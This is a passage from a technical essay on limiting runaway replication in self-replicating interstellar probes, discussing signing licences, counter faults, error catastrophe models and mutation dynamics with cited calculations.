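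The origin could prevent this by allowing each probe exactly two licences and no replacements, but the fleet could not then make up for accidents. If half of all copies failed before reproducing, each probe would leave only one successor on average, and the expansion would stall.

A fault might also change the rules or the counter inside the module. If a 32-bit counter holds the number 2 and a cosmic ray flips its highest bit, it will hold 2,147,483,650. Error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit, but it would not fix a counter that never advances because a worn tool built it incorrectly. Hash-based keys would limit the damage, because a counter that jumped ahead could not create new keys and a stuck counter would leave evidence of key reuse.

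Of these three faults, extra requests to an intact module seem the most likely to cause runaway copying by accident. The fault can be almost anywhere in the main computer, the sensors or the factory, which are all far larger and more complicated than the module, and nobody has to extract the key. This is only true if the module's rules depend on what the rest of the probe reports. With a strict limit of two, the fault would have to be in the counter or the rules, which are small enough for the designers to protect with spare copies. A leaked key seems the least likely cause, because someone would also have to exploit it.

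### The dispute over mutation rates

Nobody has been able to measure how often a self-replicating probe would mutate. Sagan and Newman thought a mutation might eventually produce probes that ignored every limit on reproduction. They were replying to a 1980 paper by the physicist Frank Tipler, who, according to Wiley, had already conceded the danger and proposed an answer. Engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, so they could build in restrictions that would prevent any mutated probe from ever functioning. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough.

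Wiley supports this with two comparisons. Computers refresh every bit of main memory many times a second, and almost no errors go undetected. The human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copies needed to explore the Galaxy, yet many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that even without good engineering, a galaxy-wide fleet should have about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk.

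The comparison with computers is good evidence that a probe could copy its files accurately. A 32-bit checksum would miss about one random change in four billion, and a 256-bit digest would miss practically none. But neither helps if the fault is in the part that does the checking.

The comparison with cells is weaker because it assumes that probes copy themselves as reliably as cells divide. Evolution has had billions of years to make cells more reliable, and the immune system destroys many of the cells that go wrong. A runaway line of probes could also outlast the civilization that launched it, whereas a cancer usually dies with its patient.

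Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes errors that a checksum cannot catch. Machines cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy, so a slightly inaccurate factory may build an even less accurate one, even though the blueprint is unchanged. Biologists call the resulting collapse an error catastrophe. They once worried it might happen in living cells, where ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, help to make new ribosomes. Models showed that the errors settle at a steady level if the ribosomes are accurate enough, as they normally are in healthy cells.

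In Kowald's simple model, each generation works 95 percent as well as the one before:

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

S is how well a probe of generation n works, and T is the number of years it needs to make a copy. The first generation takes 500 years. Copying slows as S falls and stops after 45 generations, when S drops below 0.1. If the stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take another 114,000, and the probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

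Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this with better quality control, but argues that they wouldn't want to. More checks would slow down copying, and designers who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This may be true of some civilizations, but Kowald's explanation for why we see no probes requires it to be true of all of them. The model also makes every line decline at the same rate. If some factories were more accurate than others, their descendants would keep copying after the rest had stopped.

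A licensing system would still be needed even if the probes faced an error catastrophe, because the catastrophe would limit how far they spread much more than how many there are. With two copies per probe, 45 generations would produce about 70 trillion probes. The order in which parts fail also matters. If the counter in the signing module wore out in generation 20 and the factory in generation 45, the line could copy itself for 25 generations without a working counter.

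Ellery replies to Sagan and Newman, and also to Kowald, with three safeguards. Error-correcting codes would keep the blueprint intact, a limit on the number of generations would stop any line that went wrong, and precise measurement and calibration would keep the factories accurate. Calibration answers Kowald, since the codes protect only data. It needs a standard that doesn't drift, and a probe could use the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. The generation limit is less dependable, because Ellery found that counters are themselves "vulnerable to cancerous runaway".

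### A one-in-a-billion fault

Suppose each new copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault that lets it sign extra licences. That is far better than the firewalls managed. About one Zyxel key in 350 leaked, and even among the Cisco devices it was one in 450,000, although neither had protection against such errors. With the 100 billion copies that Wiley estimates for exploring the Galaxy, the expected number of faults is

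100,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 100

The chance that random faults never expose a signing key or cause its misuse is about 1 in 10^43. For a 99 percent chance of avoiding every such fault, the origin would need to reduce the risk to about 1 in 10 trillion per copy.

A hundred bad probes in 100 billion would be tolerable if each one affected only the copies it made. But if the fault is in the blueprint or the factory's tools, the copies inherit it and pass it on. Suppose every probe makes two copies for 36 generations, for a total of 137 billion. Half of them are in the last generation and have no descendants, so about half of the faults can't spread. But a fault in a tenth-generation probe would pass to 134 million descendants.

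When inherited faults are included, the expected number of faulty probes rises from 137 to about 4,800. Half of this average comes from faults in the first 18 generations, and there is only about a 1-in-1,900 chance that any such fault occurs. The most likely outcome is therefore far fewer than 4,800 faulty probes, with a small risk of millions. The origin should inspect the earliest generations most carefully, and it could build several of them at home.

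These figures assume the faulty probes still make only two copies each. If the fault lets them make three, the tenth-generation probe has 3.8 trillion descendants instead of 134 million. The ratio of faulty to honest probes also grows by half each generation. Starting from one probe in a billion, the faulty probes would equal the honest ones after about 51 generations if nothing else limited either group. Making the fault ten times rarer would delay this by less than six generations.

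Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, reach a similar result for mutants that use the original probes as raw material. They let x be the number of original probes and y the number of mutants, which change over time like this:

dx/dt = (α − B)x − βxy

dy/dt = (A − γ)y + δxy + Bx

The originals multiply at rate α, turn into mutants at rate B, and are consumed by mutants at a rate that depends on β. The mutants gain from consuming originals (δ), but they can also multiply using ordinary asteroids (A) faster than they break down (γ). Once there are enough mutants, the originals die out, while the mutants keep multiplying because they don't depend on the originals for material. This happens even if B is zero and the mutation occurred only once.

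The model ignores distance and treats all the probes as one mixed population. Wiley argues that mutants could not overtake original probes already travelling outwards at full speed, so the originals might survive at the edge of the expansion while mutants took over the region behind them.

Chen and colleagues advise against programming probes to shut down when they mutate too far. They worry that a mutation might weaken the shutdown code, and that linking this code to the way probes recognize each other might produce mutants that feed only on the originals. That would slow the fleet's growth, and they treat growth as the goal. An origin that fears runaway copying would have more reason to accept the risk.

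The certificates' limits should work better against mutation than against capture. A captor can disable every verifier it controls, but a broken counter in A's signing module doesn't disable the verifiers in A's copies. Unless another fault disabled them, those verifiers would still enforce the generation limit and prevent the copies from operating outside their region. The generation limit alone could allow trillions of extra copies, so the regional limit would matter more.
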